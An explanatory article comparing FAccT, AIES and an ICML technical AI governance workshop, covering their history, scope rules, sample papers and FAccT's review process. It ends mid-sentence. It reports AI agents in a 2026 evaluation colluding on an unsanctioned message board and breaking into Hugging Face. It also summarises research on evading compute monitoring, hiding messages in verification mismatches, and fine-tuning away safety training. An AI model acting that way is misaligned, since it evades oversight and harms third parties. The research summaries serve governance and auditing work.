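# FAccT, AIES and machine learning workshops as venues for AI governance research

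## The venues and how they came about

Much of the research on how to govern artificial intelligence appears at computer science conferences rather than in law reviews or policy journals. Two of these, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), specialise in the social side of AI and have met since 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society for computing, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. A much smaller workshop on technical AI governance began in 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

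Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists also publish at these venues, but they must follow the customs of computer science, which differ from those of their own fields.

### How computer scientists publish

In most academic fields, researchers present a draft at a conference, collect comments and send the finished article to a journal, and only the journal article counts. Computer scientists submit the finished paper to the conference itself. Reviewers read the full papers, and the accepted ones appear in the proceedings, the published volume of that year's papers. Hiring committees in computer science treat these papers much as history departments treat journal articles.

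The usual explanation for publishing at these venues rather than in journals is speed. The AIES 2026 call for papers, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), set a submission deadline of 21 May and a notification date of 16 July. AAAI (2026) published the proceedings on 11 October, the day before the meeting opened. That is under five months from submission to publication, and many journals take longer than that to complete a first round of reviews.

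AIES does not accept papers that have already appeared in a journal or in another conference's proceedings. Some journals also refuse work that has already appeared in proceedings. So that authors can still submit to those journals, AIES has let them publish a one-page abstract and keep the full paper for a journal since its first call, ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017).

A paper's path through selection goes roughly like this:

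- The program chairs, who run the year's selection and take the final decisions, issue a call with a deadline.
- Papers that break a rule on length, format or anonymity get a desk rejection, meaning that the chairs turn them away without review. For AIES 2026 the limit was ten pages in two columns.
- Reviewers read what is left. Review is usually anonymous in both directions: authors take their names off the paper, and they never learn who judged it.
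- At larger conferences an area chair, a senior reviewer with a batch of papers to look after, weighs the reviews of each one and recommends a decision.
- Some conferences let authors answer the reviews before the decision, in a short written reply called a rebuttal. For its 2020 meeting ACM FAT*, as FAccT was then called, gave them a week.

Preprints, which authors post on a public server before peer review or without it, complicate anonymous review. AIES welcomes papers that are already out as preprints and asks authors not to cite the preprint in the submission. This keeps their names out of the submission, but a reviewer who searches for the title can presumably still find them.

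A workshop is a short meeting on one topic, often lasting a single day, that takes place alongside a large conference. The host conference's programme chairs choose the papers for the main programme. The host also decides which workshops to have, but each workshop's organisers choose its papers and handle everything else.

Competition for workshop slots can be stiff. NeurIPS (2026), another of the big machine learning conferences, received 454 valid workshop proposals for its December 2026 meeting and accepted 102, a little over a fifth. At least two reviewers assessed each proposal's organisers, speakers and logistics as well as its science. The selection also aimed for a balance between research areas, so a good proposal in a crowded area had worse odds. Accepted workshops that want papers then advertise their own calls for them.

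Acceptance at a NeurIPS or ICML workshop is separate from acceptance at the main conference, although the two look similar on a CV, and workshop papers usually do not count as formal publications. A workshop also may not run again the following year, because its organisers have to compete for a place each time.

### FAccT, from workshop to conference

*Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces FAccT to a workshop series called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), which first met at NeurIPS in 2014. It lists later editions at ICML in 2015 and 2018 and at KDD, a data mining conference, in 2017. The series was at first concerned with fairness in machine learning models, a narrower subject than governance.

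The standalone conference began in 2018, under the name FAT* (the asterisk is a programmers' wildcard). Dudy and colleagues describe it as an ACM conference from 2018, but Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, dates the ACM affiliation to the 2019 meeting in Atlanta. The 2019 date is probably right, because Shin had attended every year from the start and gives the more specific account.

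The 2020 meeting in Barcelona changed the conference more than the new name did. Until then it had been mainly a venue for computer scientists and lawyers, a committee member wrote in _Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP_, a message to a mailing list of internet researchers. Scholars in the social sciences and humanities had objected that a computational tweak could not by itself make a system fair. The organisers responded with separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, alongside the computer science track.

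They also added sessions called CRAFT, short for Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency, to bring in people from outside academia. Shin attended two and enjoyed them, but thought the ordinary eight-minute talks were too short for an audience from so many disciplines. One CRAFT panel discussed when engineers should decline to build a system, and its speakers talked about regulating AI somewhat the way governments regulate weapons.

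The organisers had said in the 2020 call that the conference would be renamed. Shin reports that the name changed immediately after the Barcelona conference, and by August ACM FAccT (2020) was inviting papers as the conference "formerly known as ACM FAT*". Governance became part of the conference's scope gradually. Dudy and colleagues report that the scope has since widened to include sociotechnical governance, law and policy, and philosophy.

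### AIES, a joint venture of two societies

AAAI and ACM set up AIES quickly. ACM SIGAI, ACM's special interest group on AI, announced the conference on 20 September 2017, with a deadline of 31 October and a meeting planned for the following February in New Orleans, alongside AAAI's main conference. AIES sold out at over 300 people, according to a retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

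The founders of AIES wanted it to include several disciplines from the beginning. The first program chairs covered AI, jobs, law and philosophy, with Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, as the chair for jobs. The topics included "Fairness and Transparency in AI systems" as well as "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI", subjects that matter to people worried about very powerful systems. The sponsors listed in AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which are both concerned with catastrophic risk.

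The first AIES programme also included a session on AI and governance, with papers on an international regulatory body and on regulating for AI accidents (Abel, 2018, *AAAI 2018 Notes*). So AIES was open to both kinds of concern in its first year, whereas FAccT's predecessor had started from one of them.

The 2026 AIES call leaves it unclear whether ACM is still a full partner. Its heading reads "9th AAAI Conference", without ACM, but a paragraph lower down has "AAAI/ACM". Most other pages for 2026 keep both names, including AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities*, the title page of the proceedings, and Smith's (2026) programme preview, *What's on the programme at #AIES2026?*. However, both names could remain in use after the arrangement has ended, so who does the work of running the conference is better evidence.

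The publisher of the AIES proceedings has changed from ACM to AAAI. According to the first call, the proceedings would appear in ACM's digital library. The archive menu on AIES's *Keynote Speakers* page links to ACM for the 2022 volume and to AAAI for 2024 and 2025. AAAI's *Archives* list AAAI as publisher and copyright holder for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

When ACM SIGAI sponsors or co-sponsors a conference, it takes on "financial and technical responsibility" and ACM holds the copyright in the proceedings. The copyright arrangement no longer applies to AIES. AAAI runs the registration site, where it calls AIES one of its flagship conferences. AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024) names AAAI as the only sponsor.

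ACM is still involved, however. *Conference Reports* (2025), in SIGAI's newsletter AI Matters, credits both societies with organising AIES 2024 and lists SIGAI among the sponsors of the student track. ACM members could still get the member rate in 2026 if they wrote to AAAI to ask for it, and AIES's website still links to ACM's policies on authorship and peer review. Most likely, AAAI now runs and publishes the conference, while ACM remains a partner in name and shares some of the benefits. It is unclear how the two societies now divide the costs.

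### The technical AI governance workshops

The newest venue is the *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (TAIG), which Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025) first held on Saturday 19 July 2025 at ICML, a conference mostly about building models. The workshop ran from nine to five, and its programme lists more than two dozen groups of authors.

A second edition (TAIGR, with an R for research) followed at ICML 2026 in Seoul. Soder and Wei's proposal, *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, defines the field as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Its examples are evaluations of what a model can do, safeguards against harm, and access controls that limit who can use it. Soder and Wei argue for a workshop because interest is growing but the field has no "consistent, dedicated venue".

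Researchers in algorithmic fairness were in a similar position in 2014, and FAT/ML took about four years to become a conference. That shows the route exists. It is weak evidence that this workshop will take it, since most workshops never become conferences and two editions are not much of a record. For now the difference in scale is large:

| Venue | Latest edition | Place | Indication of size |
|---|---|---|---|
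| FAccT | 25–28 June 2026 | Montréal, Canada | 1,966 members in its general Slack channel |
| AIES | 12–14 October 2026 | Malmö, Sweden | More than 2,400 pages of main-track papers |
| TAIGR | July 2026, at ICML | Seoul, South Korea | More than two dozen groups of authors at the 2025 edition |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the units differ. The Slack figure, from Dudy and colleagues, counts people who joined an online channel, many of whom may not have gone to Montréal. The ICML dates come from AIhub, a site for AI news and events. The next FAccT is due to open on 21 June 2027, according to AIhub's later listing.

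### Two research communities

The people who write about AI governance at these venues fall roughly into two groups, with different ideas of what most needs governing.

Fairness-focused governance research studies discrimination and other harms from systems already in use, accountability for those harms, and the rules that address them. A typical question is whether a housing-search chatbot steers people towards different neighbourhoods according to their race. Hana Samad and colleagues published a paper on racial steering in housing search in the AIES 2026 proceedings.

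Frontier-risk governance research studies severe risks from the most capable AI systems and the rules and technical checks that address those risks. A typical question is which tests a developer should have to run before releasing a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Much of this work concerns harms that have not happened yet, so researchers often have to argue from tests and scenarios, whereas a fairness researcher could point to a record of decisions about real people.

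The labels describe kinds of work better than they describe people, and much of the work falls between them. The same AIES volume has a paper by Lily Stelling and colleagues on the promises and limits of governing AI through evaluations. That topic is central for anyone concerned with frontier risk, but the findings could also be useful to auditors of hiring software. Another paper, by Chris Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Alan Chan, is about AI agents flooding government services. It deals with what increasingly capable agents can do, but the harm would fall on ordinary public offices and the people who depend on them.

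## What governance work each venue admits

FAccT has the most explicit rules on which governance papers are in scope. AIES relies mostly on a long list of suggested topics, and the organisers of the ICML workshop define their field in one sentence.

### FAccT's "big tent"

FAccT's rules go back to a strategic plan that its executive committee agreed in January 2019, the conference's second year. The plan (FAccT, 2019) defines the conference's "topical core" as research on understanding and reducing the sociotechnical problems of computational decision-making systems. These problems come from a system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a fairly accurate tool for spotting welfare fraud might still do damage because caseworkers treat every flag as proof.

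The committee wanted a "big tent" around this core and asked for the broadest possible reading of the core's key terms. The systems could range from those that directly deny people something, such as a loan, to those that cause harm indirectly by how they portray a group. The methods could be theoretical, statistical or qualitative, or the author could build something. The problems only had to be "realistic over the near-term".

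The plan also excludes work that doesn't engage deeply with the social side of a problem and work on "purely hypothetical" sociotechnical problems. The first exclusion would probably rule out a paper that presents a faster fairness algorithm without considering who would use it.

The near-term limit and the ban on purely hypothetical problems differ slightly. A paper might propose rules for a country that has replaced all its judges with software. If a few courts are already trying out such software, the problem is not purely hypothetical, but replacing every judge is hardly realistic over the near term. The committee did not define "near-term", so it is hard to know how it would judge such a paper.

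It is also unclear how much influence the plan has. FAccT describes it as aspirational and "more fluid than the bylaws", a guide to the committees' thinking. The committee promised to revisit its goals at least every five years, and to change the core or the bounds only explicitly and with great care. The document records only one revision, the change of name in January 2020, and does not show whether the committee carried out the promised reviews. Still, the program chairs for 2026 wrote that they were committed to the plan's big tent, so people who choose papers do read it.

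### What the 2027 call keeps and what it adds

FAccT's call for its 2027 meeting repeats both exclusions from the strategic plan almost word for word. It excludes work that lacks deep engagement with the social components of computing or that focuses on "purely hypothetical concerns". The call omits the plan's phrase about the near term, so authors who read only the call see a looser test.

The conference's scope has widened since 2019. The program chairs now invite research on "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing", which covers far more than systems that make decisions about people. Their list of 36 topics includes the regulation and governance of computational systems, threat models and mitigations, sociotechnical approaches to AI safety, red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its failures), assurance testing, and licensing and liability. These topics cover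 a good deal of the work done by researchers who worry about frontier risk. Because the list specifies "sociotechnical" approaches to AI safety, a purely mathematical result about training would still need something about the people and institutions involved.

Parts of the call are hard to reconcile with the exclusion. One listed topic is foresight studies of technologies, and one of the conference's subject labels covers people's interactions with "real or envisioned" systems, including speculative design. So the chairs can hardly mean that every paper must be about an existing system. Most likely, a paper may start from an imagined system if it presents evidence about actual people or institutions, such as interviews with nurses about a proposed triage tool. The scope of the exclusion depends on the word "purely", which reviewers have to interpret in each case.

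### The six focus areas, and how much of FAccT is policy

Authors also choose one or more of six focus areas, the labels that FAccT uses to match papers with reviewers. FAccT (2026) published the number of accepted papers that had each label as their primary one:

| Focus area | Work it covers | Accepted papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | Audits and tests of systems for harms and risks, and studies of the tests themselves | 115 |
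| Experiences and interactions | How people perceive and use systems, with design and participatory methods | 78 |
| Power and practice | Norms and power relations around computing, drawing on history, anthropology and sociology | 40 |
| System development and deployment | Building or analysing systems so as to make them fairer, safer, more private and so on | 32 |
| Law and policy | Regulation, governance and legal doctrine, and how well they work | 30 |
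| Normative foundations and implications | Moral, political and other philosophical questions about systems and their governance | 30 |

Law and policy accounts for 30 of 325 papers, or about 9%, compared with 35% for evaluations. The 9% figure understates the share of FAccT papers that bear on policy.

This is partly because of how papers are counted. Authors could select several focus areas in FAccT's 2026 call, but the published figures cover only the primary one. A paper with evaluations first and law and policy second is counted only under evaluations.

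The definitions overlap as well. *Auditing the Audits*, by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, received an honourable mention in FAccT's *Announcing Best Paper Awards* (2025). New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Gerchick and colleagues used a mix of methods to show the limits of the resulting audits. The paper is plainly a study of evaluation practices, but it is also a study of whether a law works, which FAccT's definition places under law and policy, so the authors could reasonably have put either label first.

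A best paper from the same year, by Basileal Imana and colleagues, tested Meta's efforts to prevent discrimination in ad delivery. They found that the measures can make ads less useful to users and advertisers without improving anyone's access to opportunities. That finding is relevant to any regulator considering requiring such measures, even though the paper is an audit with no legal analysis in its title. The same is true of *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which sets out design requirements for having an outsider vouch for an AI system and describes a prototype the team built and tested.

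The total depends on how broadly one defines policy research. Almost any audit could be relevant to some rule, so counting all 115 evaluation papers would greatly overstate it. Counting every paper that listed law and policy among its areas would be a better measure. The figure of 30 also can't be used to judge how hard it is for a law paper to be accepted, because FAccT did not publish the number of submissions in each area.

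### AIES and the ICML workshop

The 2026 AIES call has no list of excluded work. It groups suggested topics under five headings, and the first topic under the first heading is "Governance, regulation, control, safety, and security of AI". A later entry covers control, alignment and scalable oversight, which are central subjects in frontier-risk research. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, and scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work is too extensive or too difficult for people to check directly. "Human-level AI", a topic in the first AIES call, is no longer a suggested topic.

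The AIES organisers especially encourage papers about real deployments and institutions, papers that connect ethical claims to concrete legal or organisational settings, and comparisons between countries. This pushes authors in the same direction as FAccT's near-term rule, but less strongly, since a paper about a future system is at a disadvantage but still eligible. The emphasis may be recent. The description of the 2025 meeting that AAAI printed with the proceedings includes the same invitation to scholars of law, policy, philosophy and the social sciences, but doesn't mention deployment.

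AIES also wants papers that suit readers from several disciplines. A very technical author could find this harder to satisfy than the topic list.

The ICML workshop's test is whether technical work helps to govern AI. Soder and Wei's definition does not require that the harm be near or that anyone has already suffered it, and some of the accepted papers reflect this breadth. Six papers at the 2026 workshop came from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed an international agreement restricting AI training (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026).

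Two of the six are by Robi Rahman, and both are technical. In one, Rahman simulated training that a developer spreads over many small, separate groups of chips to escape monitoring. Passing the highest threshold now in regulation, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would take less than $4 billion of hardware, which the organisations most likely to try this could afford. In the other, Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that detects whether a chip is training a model from its memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on it.

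Other papers are technical only in a loose sense. Aaron Scher's paper covers ways states could check that a rival was obeying limits on AI research, including international search warrants and ordinary intelligence gathering. Peter Barnett's argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI if they wait too long, because chips, algorithms and dangerous models will have spread. Either paper would fit in a policy journal. Six papers from one organisation are too few to show what is typical of the workshop, but they show that its reviewers accept work about agreements that no state has signed.

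### A FAccT paper on the EU's AI Act

At FAccT 2026, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues asked whether the accuracy and transparency that the European Union's AI Act demands mean much for the individual, in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. Its subject makes it look like a law and policy paper, but it relies on a statistical idea, predictive multiplicity.

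Several models can be equally accurate overall and still decide many individual cases differently. Suppose two lending models are each 90% accurate, so each gets 100 of 1,000 applicants wrong. They make the same decision about everyone if their mistakes are identical, but decide differently about 200 people if none of their mistakes overlap. The outcome for those 200 applicants depends on which model the bank chose.

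Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that this is a problem for the Act's requirements, since a good overall score can hide decisions that are close to arbitrary. They compare the statistical finding with the legal text. They recommend that the companies that supply such systems and the organisations that use them look for the conflicting cases and bring in human oversight. One way to find these cases would be to train several comparable models and flag every applicant who gets different results from them.

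A bank could act on the recommendation now. However, the recommendation does not specify what the human should do with a flagged case, and the oversight will be expensive if 200 applicants in 1,000 need a second look.

### A FAccT paper on how much auditors need to see

FAccT has also published work from people close to the frontier-risk side. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, asked how much access an outside auditor needs to judge an AI system. The 21 authors included researchers from Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, as well as from MIT and Harvard Law School. They ran no new experiments. They surveyed the technical literature and sorted audits by what the auditor may see:

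- With black-box access, the auditor can send the system inputs and look at the outputs.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word.
- With white-box access, the auditor sees everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and can train it further.
- "Outside-the-box" access is to information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as the training data, documentation and internal test results.

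Their first argument against relying on black-box audits is that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so an audit that finds no failures shows very little. With white-box access, an auditor can search more directly by calculating which small changes to an input push the model towards failure. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short period of extra training. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so an auditor can use it to bring out abilities that the developer had suppressed but not removed.

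One of Casper and colleagues' examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect conversations in which it doesn't pander. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model internally represents a user as liberal or conservative. If the auditor finds no such representation, this kind of pandering is much less likely. The example is a little oversimplified, since a poor search could miss the representation. They acknowledge that such methods were still imperfect.

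Casper and colleagues use precedents to answer the objection that auditors might leak the model. Auditors could work through an interface that runs their tests without letting them copy the weights, or they could work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle secrets under contracts, professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules.

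They concluded that audit reports should state what access the auditors had, and that anyone who wants more scrutiny should give auditors more access. They sent a related comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One policy they had in mind was President Biden's executive order requiring developers of certain models to share test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than a year after the paper appeared.

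*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works on any kind of model. Setting this minimum is compatible with wanting more access, although the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests a disagreement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open the difficult question of which situations call for stronger access.

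Casper, Wei and Bucknall, who co-wrote the FAccT paper, all moved on to the newer venue. Bucknall and colleagues organised the 2025 workshop, where Casper and Wei presented, and Wei then proposed the 2026 edition with Lisa Soder.

### An AIES paper on governing through evaluations

Casper and colleagues examined what makes an audit informative. The AIES 2026 paper by Stelling and colleagues is about a related problem for regulators, which is how much of a rule can be based on test results.

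The paper has a direct policy use because the AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. If the tests miss important dangers, a company could comply fully and still release a harmful model. The subject fits the first line of AIES's topic list, but it would fit FAccT's evaluations area and the workshop's definition about as well, so the scope rules do not explain why a paper like this ended up at one venue and not another.

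### A workshop paper on checking a rival's computers

The best paper at the 2026 ICML workshop is much further from FAccT's core. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) starts from an agreement between rival states to limit AI development. An inspector wants to know whether a data centre ran the work its owner declared. The natural check is to rerun some of the declared computations and compare the answers.

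The answers usually differ slightly, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But if the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The chips that run AI models add huge numbers of terms in parallel, in an order that varies with the setup. Inspectors therefore have to accept approximate matches, and a cheating owner can hide secret messages or extra work within the differences they allow.

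Cankaya, who works at MIRI, tested whether the differences are really random by running the same prompts repeatedly with standard software on rented Nvidia chips. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The results were identical to the last bit, even on separate chips of the same model, as long as the chip model, the software, the number format, the batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together) and the way of splitting the work between chips stayed the same. True randomness appeared only in some AI models with compressed weights, where the software adds partial results in whatever order they arrive.

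Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so that the inspector would not need the same hardware. For one type of block in a small language model, the program reproduced every intermediate value computed by four kinds of Nvidia chip. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million values at a length of 4,000 tokens.

Inspectors would not have to re-run everything. If an owner misreports a share *p* of the records, and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

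$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. The total number of records does not matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the scheme is practical even for a huge data centre. Cankaya estimates that it needs tens to hundreds of processors running continuously. However, the most demanding case in the appendix needs about 275 processors, multiplied by at least ten for the imitation itself, which brings the total to well over two thousand.

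The result means that an owner who records a few facts about the setup can no longer dismiss small mismatches as noise. But the method has gaps. When the model was processing prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size did not affect the output, so an owner could secretly add requests at that stage without changing the answers. The experiments covered only running models, while many proposed agreements focus more on training them. Re-running declared work also cannot reveal undeclared chips.

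### Which papers could have gone elsewhere

The table gives an interpretation of the published rules. The verdicts do not come from any programme committee.

| Paper | FAccT | AIES | ICML workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frohnapfel and colleagues | Appeared there | Yes, it ties a legal duty to a concrete problem | Probably, as a way of checking compliance |
| Casper and colleagues | Appeared there | Yes | Yes, evaluations are one of the workshop's examples |
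| Stelling and colleagues | Probably, if they deal with the institutions that use the tests | Appeared there | Probably, if the analysis is technical enough |
| Cankaya | Doubtful on both exclusions | Eligible by topic, but hard going for a mixed audience | Appeared there |

Both of FAccT's exclusions apply to Cankaya's paper, because it contains almost nothing about people or institutions and is meant to support an agreement that does not exist. Scher's paper on search warrants and intelligence gathering would do better on the exclusion of work with little social content, but no better on the exclusion of hypothetical work.

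FAccT might accept the same technique if the paper framed it around a different problem. Suppose a hospital pays for a particular model and wants to be sure that the supplier is not secretly running a cheaper one. This is a realistic worry with identifiable victims, and exact re-computation would help if an outsider trusted by both sides could hold a copy of the model. The mathematics would be the same, so FAccT's rule is partly about which problem an author puts first.

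### Testing the near-term rule

Such a rule is useful because an author who has to name a realistic problem generally also has to say who suffers from it and give evidence, and reviewers can check both. Without the rule, an author writing about an imagined catastrophe can assume whatever supports the argument. If a problem already affects people, they can also correct a researcher who has misunderstood their situation.

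However, what counts as realistic changes with the news. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

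In the spring of that year, a FAccT reviewer could have said, with some justification, that the question of who should be liable when one company's agents band together and attack another company was purely hypothetical. By September, a paper on that question could have cited a victim and an outside investigation. The objection would then have been very hard to sustain, even if the paper's legal argument was the same.

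A defender of the rule can reply that a paper should become admissible only once there is evidence for it, as happened here. But waiting for evidence delays publication. Submissions for FAccT 2027 closed on 3 November 2026 and the meeting is in June 2027, so its first papers on the break-in will come out about eleven months after it happened. AIES had closed its 2026 submissions in May, before the break-in. A worked-out liability scheme could be available in July only if someone had written it beforehand, when it still looked speculative. If Barnett is right that governments lose options by waiting, the delay could be harmful, although a paper that FAccT rejects can still appear elsewhere.

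The rule also makes scope depend on reviewers' forecasts of AI progress, and people who study AI disagree about how fast it will be. Two reviewers who agree on a paper's quality may still disagree about whether its problem is five years away or fifty. The one who expects slower progress will judge more papers hypothetical.

Reading the rule as requiring evidence, without specifying a date, would avoid some of this. FAccT published a paper by Casper and colleagues about a kind of audit that, as far as anyone outside the companies knew, no developer of a leading model had yet allowed. Their evidence was attacks that researchers had already carried out and inspection regimes that already worked in other industries.

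## How FAccT reviews a paper

A paper's reviewers are mostly responsible for judging it, including whether its concern is "purely hypothetical." FAccT had 640 reviewers for its 2026 meeting, working under 126 area chairs and four program chairs. Since the 2025 cycle, the conference has published the guides and forms they use. FAccT (2024) explained that it did this so that authors on the committee would not know more about the process than other authors. The guides also help lawyers and philosophers, whose own fields rarely review papers this way.

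### From registration to matching

In a hypothetical example, a law professor and a computer scientist test a city's housing benefit chatbot with 500 questions and check its answers against the city's rules. They want to present the results at FAccT 2026.

Authors first register a title and abstract, by 8 January. After that they can't add or remove an author, or switch between publishing the full paper and publishing only an abstract. The program chairs use the registrations to work out what expertise they need, so the chairs may delete an entry with a title like "TBA". Authors also pick a primary and a secondary focus area on OpenReview, a paper submission and review website that FAccT adopted for 2026. They must declare conflicts of interest, which include colleagues at the same institution and anyone they have worked with in the past two years.

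The paper itself is due on 13 January. FAccT's author guide (2026) allows 14 single-column pages plus references. Authors can add an appendix, but reviewers don't have to read it, so the main evidence has to fit in the 14 pages.

The program chairs then desk-reject papers, and they can reject more later if a reviewer or area chair reports a problem. Under the reviewer guide for the 2025 meeting (FAccT, 2024), they could desk-reject a paper for being out of scope or for breaking the rules. A paper on verifying a future AI treaty could therefore have been rejected before any reviewer read it.

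Next, the chairs match papers to reviewers. Under the system FAccT (2024) described for the 2025 meeting, reviewers and area chairs read the abstracts in their focus areas and mark which papers they are eager or not eager to take. Software uses these bids to make initial assignments, which the area chairs can adjust.

FAccT (2025) reported that more than half of the 2025 submissions used evaluations as a focus area, so the label did little to narrow the choice of reviewer. The 2026 system also considered reviewers' publications. This should help distinguish an expert on benefits law from an expert on testing image recognition, even if both chose evaluations as their area.

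### What reviewers look for

Each paper typically gets three reviewers. They write comments under four headings on FAccT's reviewer form:

- Quality covers whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the authors are frank about limitations, and whether they consider the system together with its social setting.
- Clarity covers whether a reader can tell what the authors found and how they found it.
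- Originality can come from new data, theories or results, and also from bringing a method into a discipline that has not used it before.
- Significance covers whether the problem matters and whether the results are useful to practitioners, policymakers or academics.

Reviewers then rate the paper's relevance to FAccT from one to five. They therefore apply the rule about engaging with the social side of computing at least twice, under quality and under relevance.

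The last main score is overall merit, on a scale from one ("must reject") to seven ("must accept"). A six means that a respected venue in the reviewer's own field would accept the paper. A lawyer and a statistician can therefore each apply a standard they know, but the three reviewers of the chatbot audit may apply three different standards. FAccT tells reviewers on the form not to adjust their scores to match the conference's acceptance rate.

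Reviewers also rate their confidence from one to five, and authors do not see this rating. Reviewers who expect to give a one, meaning an educated guess, should tell the chairs early so that the chairs can find another reviewer.

The reviewer guide from FAccT (2026) also advises reviewers not to complain that a paper's methods are too simple, because good research doesn't need complicated ones. This matters a lot for governance papers, which often rely on interviews, a close reading of a statute or a plain count. A machine learning researcher might find it trivial to ask a chatbot 500 questions and count the wrong answers, but the count could matter to every tenant in the city.

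Reviewers also shouldn't penalise a paper for leaving out the latest AI models, especially if its argument doesn't depend on them. The chatbot audit, for example, has to test whatever the city bought. The advice is harder to follow when a paper makes claims about what AI in general can do, because a newer model may well behave differently.

Because research moves quickly, authors need not cite work released in the four months before the deadline or compare their own work with it. Reviewers should consider whether the paper is readable, without judging the authors' command of English. If a reviewer won't fix a problematic remark, the chairs can edit the review.

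### Rebuttal, discussion and the first decision

Once the reviews are in, the reviewers discuss the paper and the area chair writes a preliminary summary for the authors. According to FAccT's form for area chairs, the chair must not hint in this summary at whether the paper is likely to be accepted.

In 2026, authors received their reviews on 20 February and had three days to write a rebuttal of up to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words. They could correct errors and misunderstandings, for example if a reviewer of the chatbot audit had misread an error rate of 40% as 4%. FAccT did not allow new data or arguments about substantive disagreements, so the audit's authors could not answer a complaint about the sample by putting another 500 questions to the chatbot.

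After another round of discussion, the area chair writes a meta-review that summarises the paper and the debate about it and recommends a decision. The suggested minimum length on the form is 100 words. Area chairs also score the paper's merit on a four-point scale with no neutral option.

Area chairs can also overrule the reviewers. FAccT (2025) compares them to acting editors of a journal and credits diligent ones with getting many strong papers accepted against the reviewers' advice. An area chair who wants to do this should bring in more reviewers, read the paper in detail, write a separate review and discuss the disagreement. The program chairs expect an "extremely strong case".

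Area chairs can also recommend rejecting a paper that has good scores, which confused some authors in 2026. The program chairs explained that area chairs could rely on their own expertise and did not have to base their recommendation on scores alone. This explanation sounds more permissive than the guide.

The program chairs then read all the meta-reviews and check that area chairs have applied a consistent standard. In 2025, the chairs followed the review team whenever it was unanimous. The other 150 papers, about a fifth of those that reached reviewers, had no clear consensus. At least one program chair read the reviews, rebuttal and discussion for each of these, and others joined in when the decision was still unclear.

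FAccT's 2026 call left only six days between the rebuttal deadline on 24 February and the first decisions on 2 March. In that time, reviewers had to discuss 933 papers and area chairs had to write meta-reviews with their recommendations. Four program chairs then had to check the meta-reviews, more than 230 each if they shared them equally.

### Revision, and the odds at each stage

Until 2026 the chairs could only accept or reject a paper. Under the reviewer form, reviewers were generally supposed to suggest rejection if a paper needed significant revision, or if they would want to see the revised version before accepting it. A sound but badly organised chatbot audit could therefore have been rejected, leaving its authors to try another conference or wait a year.

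The 2026 chairs added a third option, revise and resubmit. Authors had three and a half weeks to revise, and could add a page and explain their changes in a cover letter. The same review team then had just over a week to read the new version and recommend a decision, and the program chairs calibrated again. The chairs sent out the final decisions on 15 April, a week later than planned. Authors cannot appeal these decisions.

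FAccT published most of the figures for 2026. The two figures for rejections after review come from subtraction, so they would include any papers that authors withdrew during the process.

| Stage | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 985 | |
| Desk rejected | 52 | 5% of submissions |
| Sent to reviewers | 933 | 95% of submissions |
| Rejected in the first round | 520 | 56% of reviewed papers |
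| Asked to revise | 304 | 33% of reviewed papers |
| Accepted in the first round | 109 | 12% of reviewed papers |
| Accepted after revision | 216 | 71% of papers asked to revise |
| Rejected after revision | 88 | 29% of papers asked to revise |
| Accepted in all | 325 | 33% of submissions |

A paper could get in by either of two routes, so the overall odds are:

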